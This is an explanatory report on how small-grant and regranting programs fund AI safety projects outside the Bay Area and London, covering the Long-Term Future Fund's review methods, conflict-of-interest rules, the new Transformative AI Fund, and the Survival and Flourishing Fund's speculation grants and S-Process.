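# Regranting and small-grant programs for AI safety projects outside the Bay Area and London

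## What are small-grant programs, and why do projects far from the hubs rely on them?

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies and some governments employ people to do this work, but most independent organizations in the field depend largely on donations. A small-grant program gives individuals and young groups from a few hundred dollars to about $150,000, often before they have produced much. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds within the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in August 2026 that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

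AI safety has two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and a London hub that includes Oxford and Cambridge. A non-hub project is a person, group or organization that works mainly somewhere else. Fully remote groups are a separate category. Projects of either kind can run short of runway, the time they can continue on the money they have. A group that has $15,000 and spends $5,000 a month has three months of runway.

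### Who pays

Money for AI safety was scarce until recently. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that donors gave about $9 million to the whole field in 2017. By 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late that year), was giving more than $400 million a year. Coefficient mainly directs the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. It has also begun to take on other donors, who accounted for over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The other fortune that matters most for small projects belongs to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026.

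The fullest public count of AI safety funding by funder is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a grant platform and one of the funders counted, so the figures need checking where possible. The bulletin reports that in 2025 Coefficient gave about $409 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million, Manifund $6 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known place to ask for a small grant, $1.2 million.

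The Coefficient figure is the least certain of the four. Manifund reached it by adding up two public grant lists. One of them covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of that money may have gone to other dangers, and neither list includes grants that Coefficient keeps private. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. There is also some double counting among the smaller figures, because the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund run by the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. These problems don't change the proportions much.

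### How the money gets from a donor to a project

Suppose an engineer in Seattle wants to give $100,000 to AI safety, and two people in Nairobi need $20,000 to run a training course, but they don't know about each other. An intermediary finds the project or takes its application, evaluates it, checks that the grant is legal and sends the money. The engineer gives up some control and usually pays a fee, but doesn't have to read several hundred proposals.

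Intermediaries differ mainly in who judges grants. At a foundation such as Coefficient, salaried staff investigate a grant and recommend it to their superiors. In a pooled fund such as the Long-Term Future Fund, many donors give their money to a few fund managers. In regranting, the intermediary gives a chosen individual, the regrantor, a budget of someone else's money to grant at their own discretion. According to Manifund's description of its system at launch in 2023, its staff screen each grant to make sure it is legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission. The money then goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. The Future Fund, another philanthropy, had tried regranting earlier, but Manifund lets anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 percent towards its running costs.

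A large funder can also use an intermediary. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, an organization that trains people for AI safety work, a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and in September 2026 it transferred its program of grants for people changing careers to BlueDot. BlueDot's staff then evaluate the hundreds of applicants, so Coefficient's staff only have to evaluate BlueDot.

The programs that make small grants, or that take applications from small projects, came in two waves:

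- 2017: the Long-Term Future Fund started at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, before it closed in August 2026.
- 2019: the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to organize Tallinn's giving.
- 2023: Lightspeed Grants, from the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, offered $5 million in one round.
- 2023: Austin Chen, formerly of the prediction market Manifold, founded Manifund and started its regranting.
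- 2026: BlueDot Impact, which had given away less than $10,000 in 2025, began to make grants by the hundred.
- 2026: grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money, gave out $1 million in a first round that closed in July.
- July 2026: Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, where several funders share one pool of applications.
- August 2026: EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in place of the Long-Term Future Fund.

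### Why large funders seldom make small grants

Evaluating a grant takes much the same steps whatever its size. Someone has to understand the plan, assess the people, talk to others who have worked with them, decide on conditions and write up the case for whoever approves it. A careful funder can shorten some of these steps for a small grant, but it still has to learn about applicants it doesn't know, and a person asking for $20,000 may have less of a public record than an organization asking for $2 million.

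Large funders have difficulty making many small grants because each one takes staff time. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as expecting a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $20,000 per grant, that would mean 1,500 grants, or six every working day, with about eighty minutes for each and no time for unsuccessful applications. Coefficient's average grant on the two lists that Manifund used was about $1.8 million, and seventeen grants of that size would reach $30 million.

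There are also few grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient, made a rough, twenty-minute estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full time. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalls that Coefficient turned down proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or left them in the queue, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient also said in September 2026 that staff time is the main limit. It has responded by making bigger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made in its work on catastrophic risks date from 2026.

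The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund argued in the fund's *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that, for distributing billions of dollars, noticing important considerations that others have missed matters more than evaluators' hours. But he thought small grants need dedicated staff to work through them.

The explicit claims that large funders neglect small grants come mostly from people raising money to fill the gap. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), Matt Brooks and his team write that large institutions often find it hard to evaluate grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively. EA Funds makes a similar case for its new fund, whose grants will typically stay below $150,000. Manifund wrote in 2025 that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considers a grant under $200,000. All three have a reason to present the gap as large. But Hazell and Coefficient were not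 promoting small grants, and what they report about staff time supports the same claim. Large funders do make some small grants. The smallest that Manifund found at Coefficient was $12,000.

### Who takes an application from a stranger

Size matters more because large funders mostly seek out grantees instead of choosing among the people who write to them. In 2024 Open Philanthropy said on its website that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals and to find most grants by searching and networking. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* page still listed proactive research as the main route in 2026, along with some open applications. Grantmakers go to conferences, read new work, ask people they trust for names, and sometimes come up with a project and recruit someone to lead it.

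This can be very fast for someone grantmakers want to fund. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. The process does little for a capable group that no grantmaker has met. In *Regranting in 2026*, a 2026 appeal for its own program, Manifund wrote that any grantmaker's view is limited by "their networks, geographic locations, and areas of expertise." A researcher in Berkeley can meet a grantmaker at a party, while someone in a city with no other AI safety organization probably has to submit an application form.

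Some funders don't take open applications. FAR.AI, a research organization that made grants from $12 million of Open Philanthropy's money, considered only researchers nominated by established experts, citing limited evaluation capacity on its *Grantmaking* page. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has no application route for AI safety work. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, to which the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, is one of the newer funds open to applications.

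On November 1, 2026, the main routes stood as follows.

| Funder | Who can apply | Stated decision time |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | People and new projects in AI safety or biosecurity | On average 5 days for Rapid Grants and 12 for career grants; about 4 weeks for Seed Grants |
| Manifund | Anyone who posts a public proposal | None fixed; payment can follow within a week of a regrantor's decision |
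| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Projects that submit its full application | None fixed; a week at the earliest |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage groups anywhere | First answer within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organizations, and older ones with a new project | 6 to 8 weeks, with a warning of delays |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies, in the US or abroad | At the end of each round; the second closes in mid-December |
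| Coefficient Giving | Training programs, events and other fieldbuilding | Within 3 months |
| Longview Philanthropy | Nobody at present; occasional calls | None |
| Macroscopic | Anyone by email, but most get no reply | None |
| Astralis Foundation | Nobody at present; no unsolicited requests | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | No open application | None |

The times are the funders' own targets and averages, mostly collected by Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own description, *Speculation Grants Program* (2025), confirms that a fast grant can arrive after one week and that the fund sets itself no deadline. The group with $15,000 in the bank would run out of money if it had to wait three months instead of five days. EA Funds says delays also affect individuals, who may take a safe job or start a PhD while they wait.

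Coefficient, though not a small program, also accepts unsolicited applications, so a group outside the hubs that wants to run a course or a conference can apply there if it can wait for a decision. Astralis is normally closed to such applications, but it concentrates on Asia and Europe, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In the fall of 2026, it held an open call with Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), offered about $10 million and a final decision within eight weeks, and closed to applicants on October 23.

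Most grants in that call, however, were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's standing invitation to founders of new organizations, starts at $200,000. A request for $20,000 is too small for either. A group that needs that amount can try Coefficient's fieldbuilding calls if its work fits them. Otherwise, its options are the programs in the upper part of the table, several of which are less than a year old. The group's chances depend on how each program finds and judges applicants, how much money it has to give, and whether it helps to know someone there.

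## How does a fund with an open application form judge someone it does not know?

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from strangers for years, and its managers wrote about their decisions in some detail. By 2023 the fund usually gave each application to one manager, who had a few hours to work out whether the applicant could do what they proposed. When managers didn't know an applicant, they looked at the person's earlier work, asked other researchers, and sometimes started with a very small grant. The fund closed in August 2026, but some of its managers now judge grants for other programs, and its successor has kept the open form.

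### From the form to the payment

In 2020, an engineer in Lima who wanted $30,000 for six months of interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally, would have had to wait for one of the Long-Term Future Fund's three yearly rounds. Each round drew roughly 50 applications. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which people could submit at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) guesses that this helped the fund a good deal, because it brought in projects that other funders had no way to consider. It also brought in far more work. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

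The form asked for a plan and a budget. Applicants also had to show that they had the skills for the work, and under the 2023 rules they could do so with experience, credentials or a particularly remarkable application. The fund desk-rejected some applications, turning them down at first reading without a full review. Judging by its acceptance rates, it did this to about a quarter of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and to about a fifth over the next eleven months.

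The review stage changed most over the years. In 2019 every manager read every application. The managers and two advisers each scored applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly without consulting each other, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. They then discussed by video every application that at least one of them liked, and agreed who would call the applicant or contact references. Many scores changed as a result. Almost every grant ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

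Some managers thought this favored projects that everyone considered vaguely good and nobody was excited about. Partway through the round they tried another method, in which each manager could assign 15 percent of the budget at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed the grant. Managers also proposed grants for a further 45 percent, and the fund added these up until the money ran out. The two methods produced nearly the same list, with one grant added and one dropped.

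By August 2023 the engineer's application would have gone to a single manager, whom the fund called the principal investigator. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), the principal investigator assessed the benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave a score on the same scale as before. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above its funding bar. Few of the other managers had time to add scores. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session, one manager wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the decision.

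The principal investigator largely decided how to investigate. One manager guessed in 2023 that colleagues explicitly estimated a grant's value in 5 to 20 percent of cases. Another usually asked whether the same money would do more good if it went to several imaginary grants that were each only just worth making.

Suppose three managers scored the engineer's application 3.5, 2.5 and 2, for an average of about 2.7. That would have met the fund's bar before November 2022, when it was 2.0, and in the first half of 2023, when it was 2.5, but not in August 2023, when it was 2.9. The fund first raised its bar after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended a large source of donations, and raised it again in 2023 when its own money ran low. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the bar they used from the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier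 that year.

An application that scored just below the bar could still be funded, because managers fairly often offered less money than the applicant had asked for, which made the grant better value. For a successful application, the principal investigator adjusted the budget, and the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. Legal checks and paperwork came last. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes these most clearly. The same grantmaking team launched the ARM Fund as a separate fund in December 2023. Its managers send approved grants to reviewers who know charity law, and almost all of the grants pass.

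Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant heard back after 29 days, though some waited far longer. The fund paid out 327 grants in that period.

| Period | Accepted, of all applications | Accepted, of those fully reviewed | Desk-rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% | not published | not published |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% | about 25% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% | 23.7% | about 19% |

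The last row comes from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which reports 159 approvals among 825 applications. The 2020 figure is 34 grants from 211 applications, and the desk-rejection rates are calculated from the other two columns. The share of applications rejected at first reading fell slightly while the success rate after a full review halved, so the higher bar probably explains most of the fall in the overall approval rate. These rates are approximate. The fund has also reported 263 grants from 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, which is 30 percent. The lower figure may include applications still awaiting a decision.

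### Applications near the bar

The fund published several sets of invented applications to show donors what more money would buy. For the August 2023 set, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of real applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it could support them. He and Linchuan Zhang, another manager, picked some at random from each group, and Zhang blended their details to hide who the applicants were. The fund didn't explain why each case ranked where it did, but the descriptions suggest some reasons.

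One fictional applicant had a PhD in theoretical computer science and wanted $55,000 for a year of independent work on new ways in which advanced models fail. The applicant was "highly-recommended" and lived somewhere cheap. The fund would have paid for this work even if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months.

Another applicant with a computer science PhD asked for $85,000 to move into agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The application would have passed only under the lower bar the fund used before November 2022. The applicant had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results. The fund therefore had more information about this person than about most strangers, and that information seems to have counted against them.

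The smallest of the weaker requests was for $2,000, from a PhD student who wanted to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference. It fell below any funding bar the fund had ever used. The managers didn't think the research was particularly impactful, and neither the paper's acceptance nor the small amount requested made up for that.

Zhang also described a more typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of an Ivy League or comparable university. This person might want six to twelve months of funding for a project that a fairly prominent mentor liked but the fund's managers and advisers didn't. The applicant would show some signs of commitment, such as attending a reading group or a conference run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They would also show some signs of ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang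 put the median application of this kind a little below the 2.5 bar and just above the old 2.0 bar. A longer record of relevant work, more dedication or exceptional talent would have improved Zhang's view of it, while signs of deceit or reckless behavior would have lowered it.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalized cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which were which. One was a community-building project in Southeast Asia that wanted $50,000 for a year. Its organizers had increased their active membership from 20 people to more than 250, run ten technical workshops, and reported that 45 percent of the people they first contacted stayed involved. The fund changed all proper names, so the real project may have been somewhere else. The example is still useful for groups outside the hubs because an evaluator can check figures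 like these without having met the organizers, although here they only brought the project close to the fund's bar.

The fund's managers were split over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people who want to get into AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers looked at it in detail and weren't convinced. Some managers worried that the group was running too many projects and that poor websites might put newcomers off. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had heard from many people whom the group had helped, and wanted its earlier work to continue. The managers voted to approve the grant.

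Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The reasoning, known as hits-based giving, is that a few very successful grants produce most of the benefit, and that a project everyone finds acceptable is less likely to be one of them. This helps a stranger whose unusual project wins over one manager, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on which manager reads the application.

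### What managers used in place of acquaintance

The best evidence was work that anyone could read. In 2023 Joseph Bloom asked for money to continue studying decision transformers, a type of AI model that chooses actions. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who handled the application, had read Bloom's write-up of an initial result and thought it was solid. A reference added that Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers. The fund gave him $50,000.

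Good work could persuade a manager who disagreed with its premise. Habryka had long thought Alexander Turner's research directions were unpromising, but found that Turner kept producing more insight than expected. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team Turner led and approved $220,000 for a year of his own research. By then the managers could judge him by several years of results that their grants had helped fund.

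References mattered more when managers couldn't judge the work themselves. Habryka had read little of Vanessa Kosoy's highly technical research and couldn't find anyone to explain it to him simply. He recommended $100,000 because her references were good and her comments in online discussions showed a deep understanding of the problem. The fund also gave $167,480 to a team of four with no established research record, who wanted to extend a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Larsen thought their ideas were reasonable but not amazing. He became much keener after strong references from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Colin Burns, who had helped develop the method. The four had met at MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, which gave them a way to get references that a researcher working alone in Lima might not have.

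The fund could make a very small grant instead of relying on a reference. It gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on harder ones. The grant was small enough that the managers didn't need much evidence about him, and it led to a published paper. Another person received $1,000 in July 2022 to study technical AI safety for three months and see whether it suited them, then $5,000 the following February to work on an experiment that an established researcher had proposed.

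Managers sometimes consulted outside experts. Before approving $17,000 for a study of security risks from new biotechnology, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Even so, Zhang wrote of having to defer to advisers more than was comfortable.

All this worked less well when managers knew neither the people nor the place. In 2023 the fund paid $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan that Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, organized with the Japanese company Araya. Parikh liked the idea partly because almost nobody was doing such outreach in strong Asian research communities. He approved of the British and American researchers invited, but found the Japanese ones harder to assess because he didn't know the Japanese AI scene. He trusted Conjecture to run the event competently, having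 helped other groups with similar work. He would presumably have found it harder to assess a Japanese group that applied alone.

The fund approved all of these grants and chose to write about them. They show which evidence could persuade a manager, but not how many strangers with similar evidence the fund rejected.

### Part-time managers and the people they knew

In December 2020 the fund's five managers were all volunteers. When Bergal wrote about the fund in 2023, managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy, and Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the discussion site LessWrong.

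This was partly deliberate. Parikh explains in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the fund wanted the judgment of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as technical research or running organizations. He thinks that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work and rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience. That makes it hard for them to back good ideas that most people overlook. An unknown applicant whose only asset is an unusual piece of research is probably best served by a reviewer who does similar research.

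Such people were hard to recruit, though, since they mostly preferred to do their own work. Bergal tried hiring managers she considered weaker, but this took up her time because she couldn't tell whether to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the whole application herself. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine."

The fund's managers together did the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs in 2023, or 2,700 hours if a working year is 1,800 hours. Even with no time spent on hiring, reports or fundraising, they would have a little over three hours for each application at the 2022 rate of 69 a month, and two and a half hours at 90 a month. In that time a manager can read an application and some of the applicant's earlier work, and perhaps make a call or two. It's much quicker to ask a colleague who already knows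 the applicant. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in a reply to Bergal that managers relied heavily on their networks because they were so short of time.

The managers knew people largely through their jobs. A manager who ran a research group knew its former members and their collaborators, and could easily ask them about an applicant. Applicants from outside these networks had to supply evidence that a manager could check in an afternoon.

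### What the managers did about conflicts of interest

The fund expected to give a significant share of its grants to people its managers already knew. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback* (2020), a draft policy on conflicts of interest, says so openly and gives it as the reason for keeping managers involved in most such decisions. There was already a general policy for financial and professional ties. The draft added rules for personal ones:

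- Managers would withdraw from a decision about a close relative, a romantic partner, or a former partner if the relationship had ended less than a year earlier.
- Managers could vote on a housemate or on someone from an older romantic relationship, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. The same applied if a manager's partner or very close friend depended on the applicant for money.
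- Managers would disclose a close friendship, which the draft defined as something like four hours a month together. They would also disclose working with the applicant on a project that involved at least $10,000 or 50 hours of their time.
- An ordinary friendship required nothing.

Several readers thought this was too lax. One argued that managers should withdraw if they were close friends with an applicant or working with them, and should disclose any personal friendship. Another suggested that a colleague could research the application instead, to avoid favoring people inside the community.

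The draft's author replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. If the one expert withdrew, the others would either drop a good project or take the expert's word for it, in which case their votes would mean little. The author preferred to keep the expert's vote and look for more references when the only strong supporters had a possible conflict of interest.

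The draft seems to have no public final version, so it's unclear how much of it became policy. Managers abstained over conflicts in 2019, and in the 2023 question session Zhang mentioned a small conflict with one organization and expected to withdraw if that organization applied. But by then one manager judged most applications alone, so catching conflicts depended largely on managers reporting their own and on the chair noticing any they missed.

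The argument makes sense for a team with so little time, but following it puts strangers at a disadvantage. A manager's friend could have an informed supporter with a vote, and disclosing the friendship didn't give other applicants such a supporter. The draft would have kept managers from approving grants to their partners, but it did little about the much more common case of a friend or former colleague.

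### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a different kind of staff. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full time. When the fund launched in August 2026, EA Funds was hiring an associate to work with him and spend more than 80 percent of their time on grants. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

Lundin and an associate don't have much more time between them than the old fund's managers, whose combined work amounted to one and a half full-time jobs. But grants are now their main job, so they don't have to fit applicants' deadlines around research. The old fund had more specialists, with nine managers in the summer of 2023, including temporary ones. Lundin and an associate can't know as many areas in depth, so they may need outside advice more often. EA Funds asked candidates for the associate's job to know the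 AI field well enough to have their own views.

According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the fund is always open to applications and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. Grants above $300,000 should be rare. The fund mainly aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but it also accepts some applications on other consequences of AI, such as possible AI sentience. It funds work on biological or nuclear risks only where they involve AI.

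Parikh wanted the new fund to preserve a well-known place where people could apply at any time "without needing an introduction." EA Funds also favors an open form because funders that seek out their own grantees can miss projects nobody thought to ask for. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to such projects. It also expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, which should make it easier to take a chance on an applicant without a long record.

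The fund started with about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000, and is looking for more. If it gets close to the 90 applications a month that its predecessor received in early 2023, it will have to reject nearly all of them until it raises more money. The launch announcement gives no funding bar or scoring method, so applicants can't yet tell how much a reference would count compared with a good piece of work.

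EA Funds promised quarterly reports that would fill some of these gaps, with figures on response times, totals by subject and grant size, and explanations of some representative grants. Private grants would stay out of the public database but count in the totals. EA Funds asked people to judge the fund by these reports and promised the first one before the end of 2026. That report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, though a very recent one would be easy to miss. EA Funds didn't mention a breakdown by country in its announcement, which would help show how applicants outside the hubs fare.

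## How do speculation grants, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons choose projects?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 Speculators, each with a budget for fast grants called speculation grants. An applicant needs only one Speculator to say yes, and a group of evaluators judges the grant afterwards in the fund's next full round. At the Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, one manager usually decided whether an application was good enough. Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka designed the speculation grant system, and Habryka reused much of it for Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and Lightcone Commons in 2026.

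### How an applicant gets a speculation grant

Applicants fill in a single form, at any time of year. It is both a request for a speculation grant and an application to the next full round, so even applicants who need money quickly have to submit everything the round requires. Speculators can contact applicants before deciding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects them to tell each other what they approve. A Speculator may also wait until two weeks after the round's deadline to compare all the applicants. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval, according to the fund's 2026 guidance.

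Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, lists a typical budget of $400,000 per Speculator and an average of about $500,000, so a few Speculators presumably have much more. Together they have about $20 million, five times as much as when the program began. The fund named 18 of them and gave email addresses for six. The others can also read applications from people they don't know, but those applicants don't know whom to write to.

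A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the evaluators later recommend. Suppose a Speculator approves $50,000 for a project. If the evaluators recommend $80,000, the project gets another $30,000. If they recommend only $20,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that, in the second half of that year, recipients kept $2.51 million more than its evaluators had recommended. About $0.8 million of this came from a grant that Tallinn made on his own to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which leaves about $1.7 million in speculation grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an equivalent figure of $0.59 million for 2025, in a round with $34.33 million in recommendations. So by then speculation grants mostly gave projects money sooner, and few projects received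 much more than the evaluators would have given them.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's rounds, can decline to handle a grant that a Speculator has approved if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organizations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), these opinions weren't binding, although the company had at first given Speculators the impression that the panel could veto a grant.

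Habryka told Austin Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), that the fund had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations that year. He said about 25 organizations had been relying on the money, and guessed that the delayed grants were worth between $3 million and $10 million.

### Who can apply, and how many succeed

In 2026 the fund can support charities in any country except those it considers adversarial to the United States. Companies must already be incorporated and have a bank account. The fund mainly supports companies in the US, UK, Canada and Australia, and may set stricter conditions for companies elsewhere, such as a commitment to open-source their work.

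Individuals can apply only if they have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project. The two people in Nairobi who want $20,000 for a training course would have to register a charity or find a sponsor before applying. Many applicants Chen knew asked Manifund to be their sponsor for the 2026 round. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the fund's choices but recommends a simpler way to give small amounts to individuals, because the current process suits organizations better.

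The fund also states that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds received a speculation grant. This figure leaves out applications that were never evaluated. A speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the round, and without one, an application gets in only if an evaluator adds it, which rarely happens. If 1,000 groups applied, Speculators approved 200 of them and evaluators added another five, almost 98 percent of the evaluated applications would have a speculation grant, but only 20 percent of the applicants would. The fund doesn't seem to publish the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them receive a speculation grant.

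About 120 proposals reached the full round in 2025, and the fund recommended 88 grants, a success rate of roughly 73 percent. In 2026, about 200 proposals reached the full round, and the fund recommended 115 grants in its main round, or roughly 58 percent.

### What a Speculator gains or loses

The fund records each speculation grant as an impact future, which later raises or lowers the Speculator's budget. It explains the calculation with an invented Speculator called Alice, who has $200,000:

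1. Alice approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000.
2. In the next round, the evaluators estimate what the grant was worth. They count the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round as $1 and measure every other dollar against it. By this measure, the $50,000 grant was worth $33,000.
3. Tallinn decides how much money to put back into the Speculators' budgets. In this example, he chooses three times the total value of all their grants, so the fund multiplies the value of each grant by 3. Alice's grant earns her $99,000.
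4. Her new budget is $150,000 plus $99,000, or $249,000.

Alice's budget is only an entry in the fund's spreadsheet that shows how much money she can recommend, none of which belongs to her. If she is also an evaluator in the round, the fund ignores her estimates when it values her grant.

With a factor of 3, Alice's budget grows if the evaluators value her grant at more than a third of its cost, or about $16,700. If they value it at nothing, she has $150,000 left. With a factor of 1, she could never gain, because no dollar can count for more than the best one. The factor is the same for every Speculator in a round. If Tallinn replaced exactly what the Speculators had spent, Alice would gain only if her grant was worth more per dollar than the average speculation grant.

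This gives Speculators a reason to avoid projects that the evaluators may not be able to assess. Suppose Alice is sure that the $20,000 course in Nairobi is excellent, but thinks there is an even chance that the evaluators will either agree and value it at $12,000 or be unable to assess it and value it at nothing. With a factor of 3, her budget would get back either $36,000 or nothing, an average of $18,000 and so an expected loss of $2,000. If she gave the $20,000 to a Berkeley group that the evaluators know well and would certainly value at $8,000, her budget would get back $24,000. She would therefore have more left to grant if she funded the Berkeley group, even if the Nairobi course is the better project.

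Speculators don't have to follow this incentive, since the fund explicitly allows them to spend some or all of their budgets on projects that the evaluators are unlikely to value. The risk may also shrink because the evaluators judge a speculation grant some months after a Speculator approves it. By then the course in Nairobi may have taken place, and its organizers could report how many people finished it. But a Speculator who often backs projects that evaluators don't value will have less to give in later years, unless the fund steps in. The fund says all these calculations are its default and might change. It doesn't seem to publish changes in individual budgets, which would show how strong the incentive is in practice.

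### How the full round combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of its full-round evaluators, called Recommenders, using a method called the S-Process (the S stands for simulation). For each project they want to fund, Recommenders draw a curve that shows how much good an extra dollar would do, depending on how much the project already has. A program then simulates the Recommenders taking turns to spend the money, each putting a little into whichever project they value most at that point. The Recommenders discuss the results, can change their curves, and run the program again.

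This simplified example shows how the cost is shared, with one score per project instead of a curve. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have $60,000 to spend, and four projects have applied.

| Project | Amount needed | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chloe's score | Average score | Grant under the S-Process | Grant by average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | $60,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
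| Policy institute | $80,000 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 5.3 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Conference | $40,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Training course | $40,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | $40,000 | $0 |

All three like the research group best, so they pay $20,000 each and have $40,000 left. Ben and Chloe spend the rest of their money on the policy institute. Ana spends hers on the training course, which the other two think is worthless. Nobody has money left for the conference, although all three quite like it. A fund that ranked projects by average score would have paid for the conference and rejected the course.

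The S-Process therefore favors a project that one evaluator loves over one that everyone mildly likes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process that way. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also leaned towards projects with one very excited supporter, but colleagues could still lower the average score. In the S-Process, Ben and Chloe can only try to change Ana's mind. In the 2023 rounds, Recommenders could also have the fund mark a grant with an asterisk to show their public opposition, though nobody did in the second half of the year.

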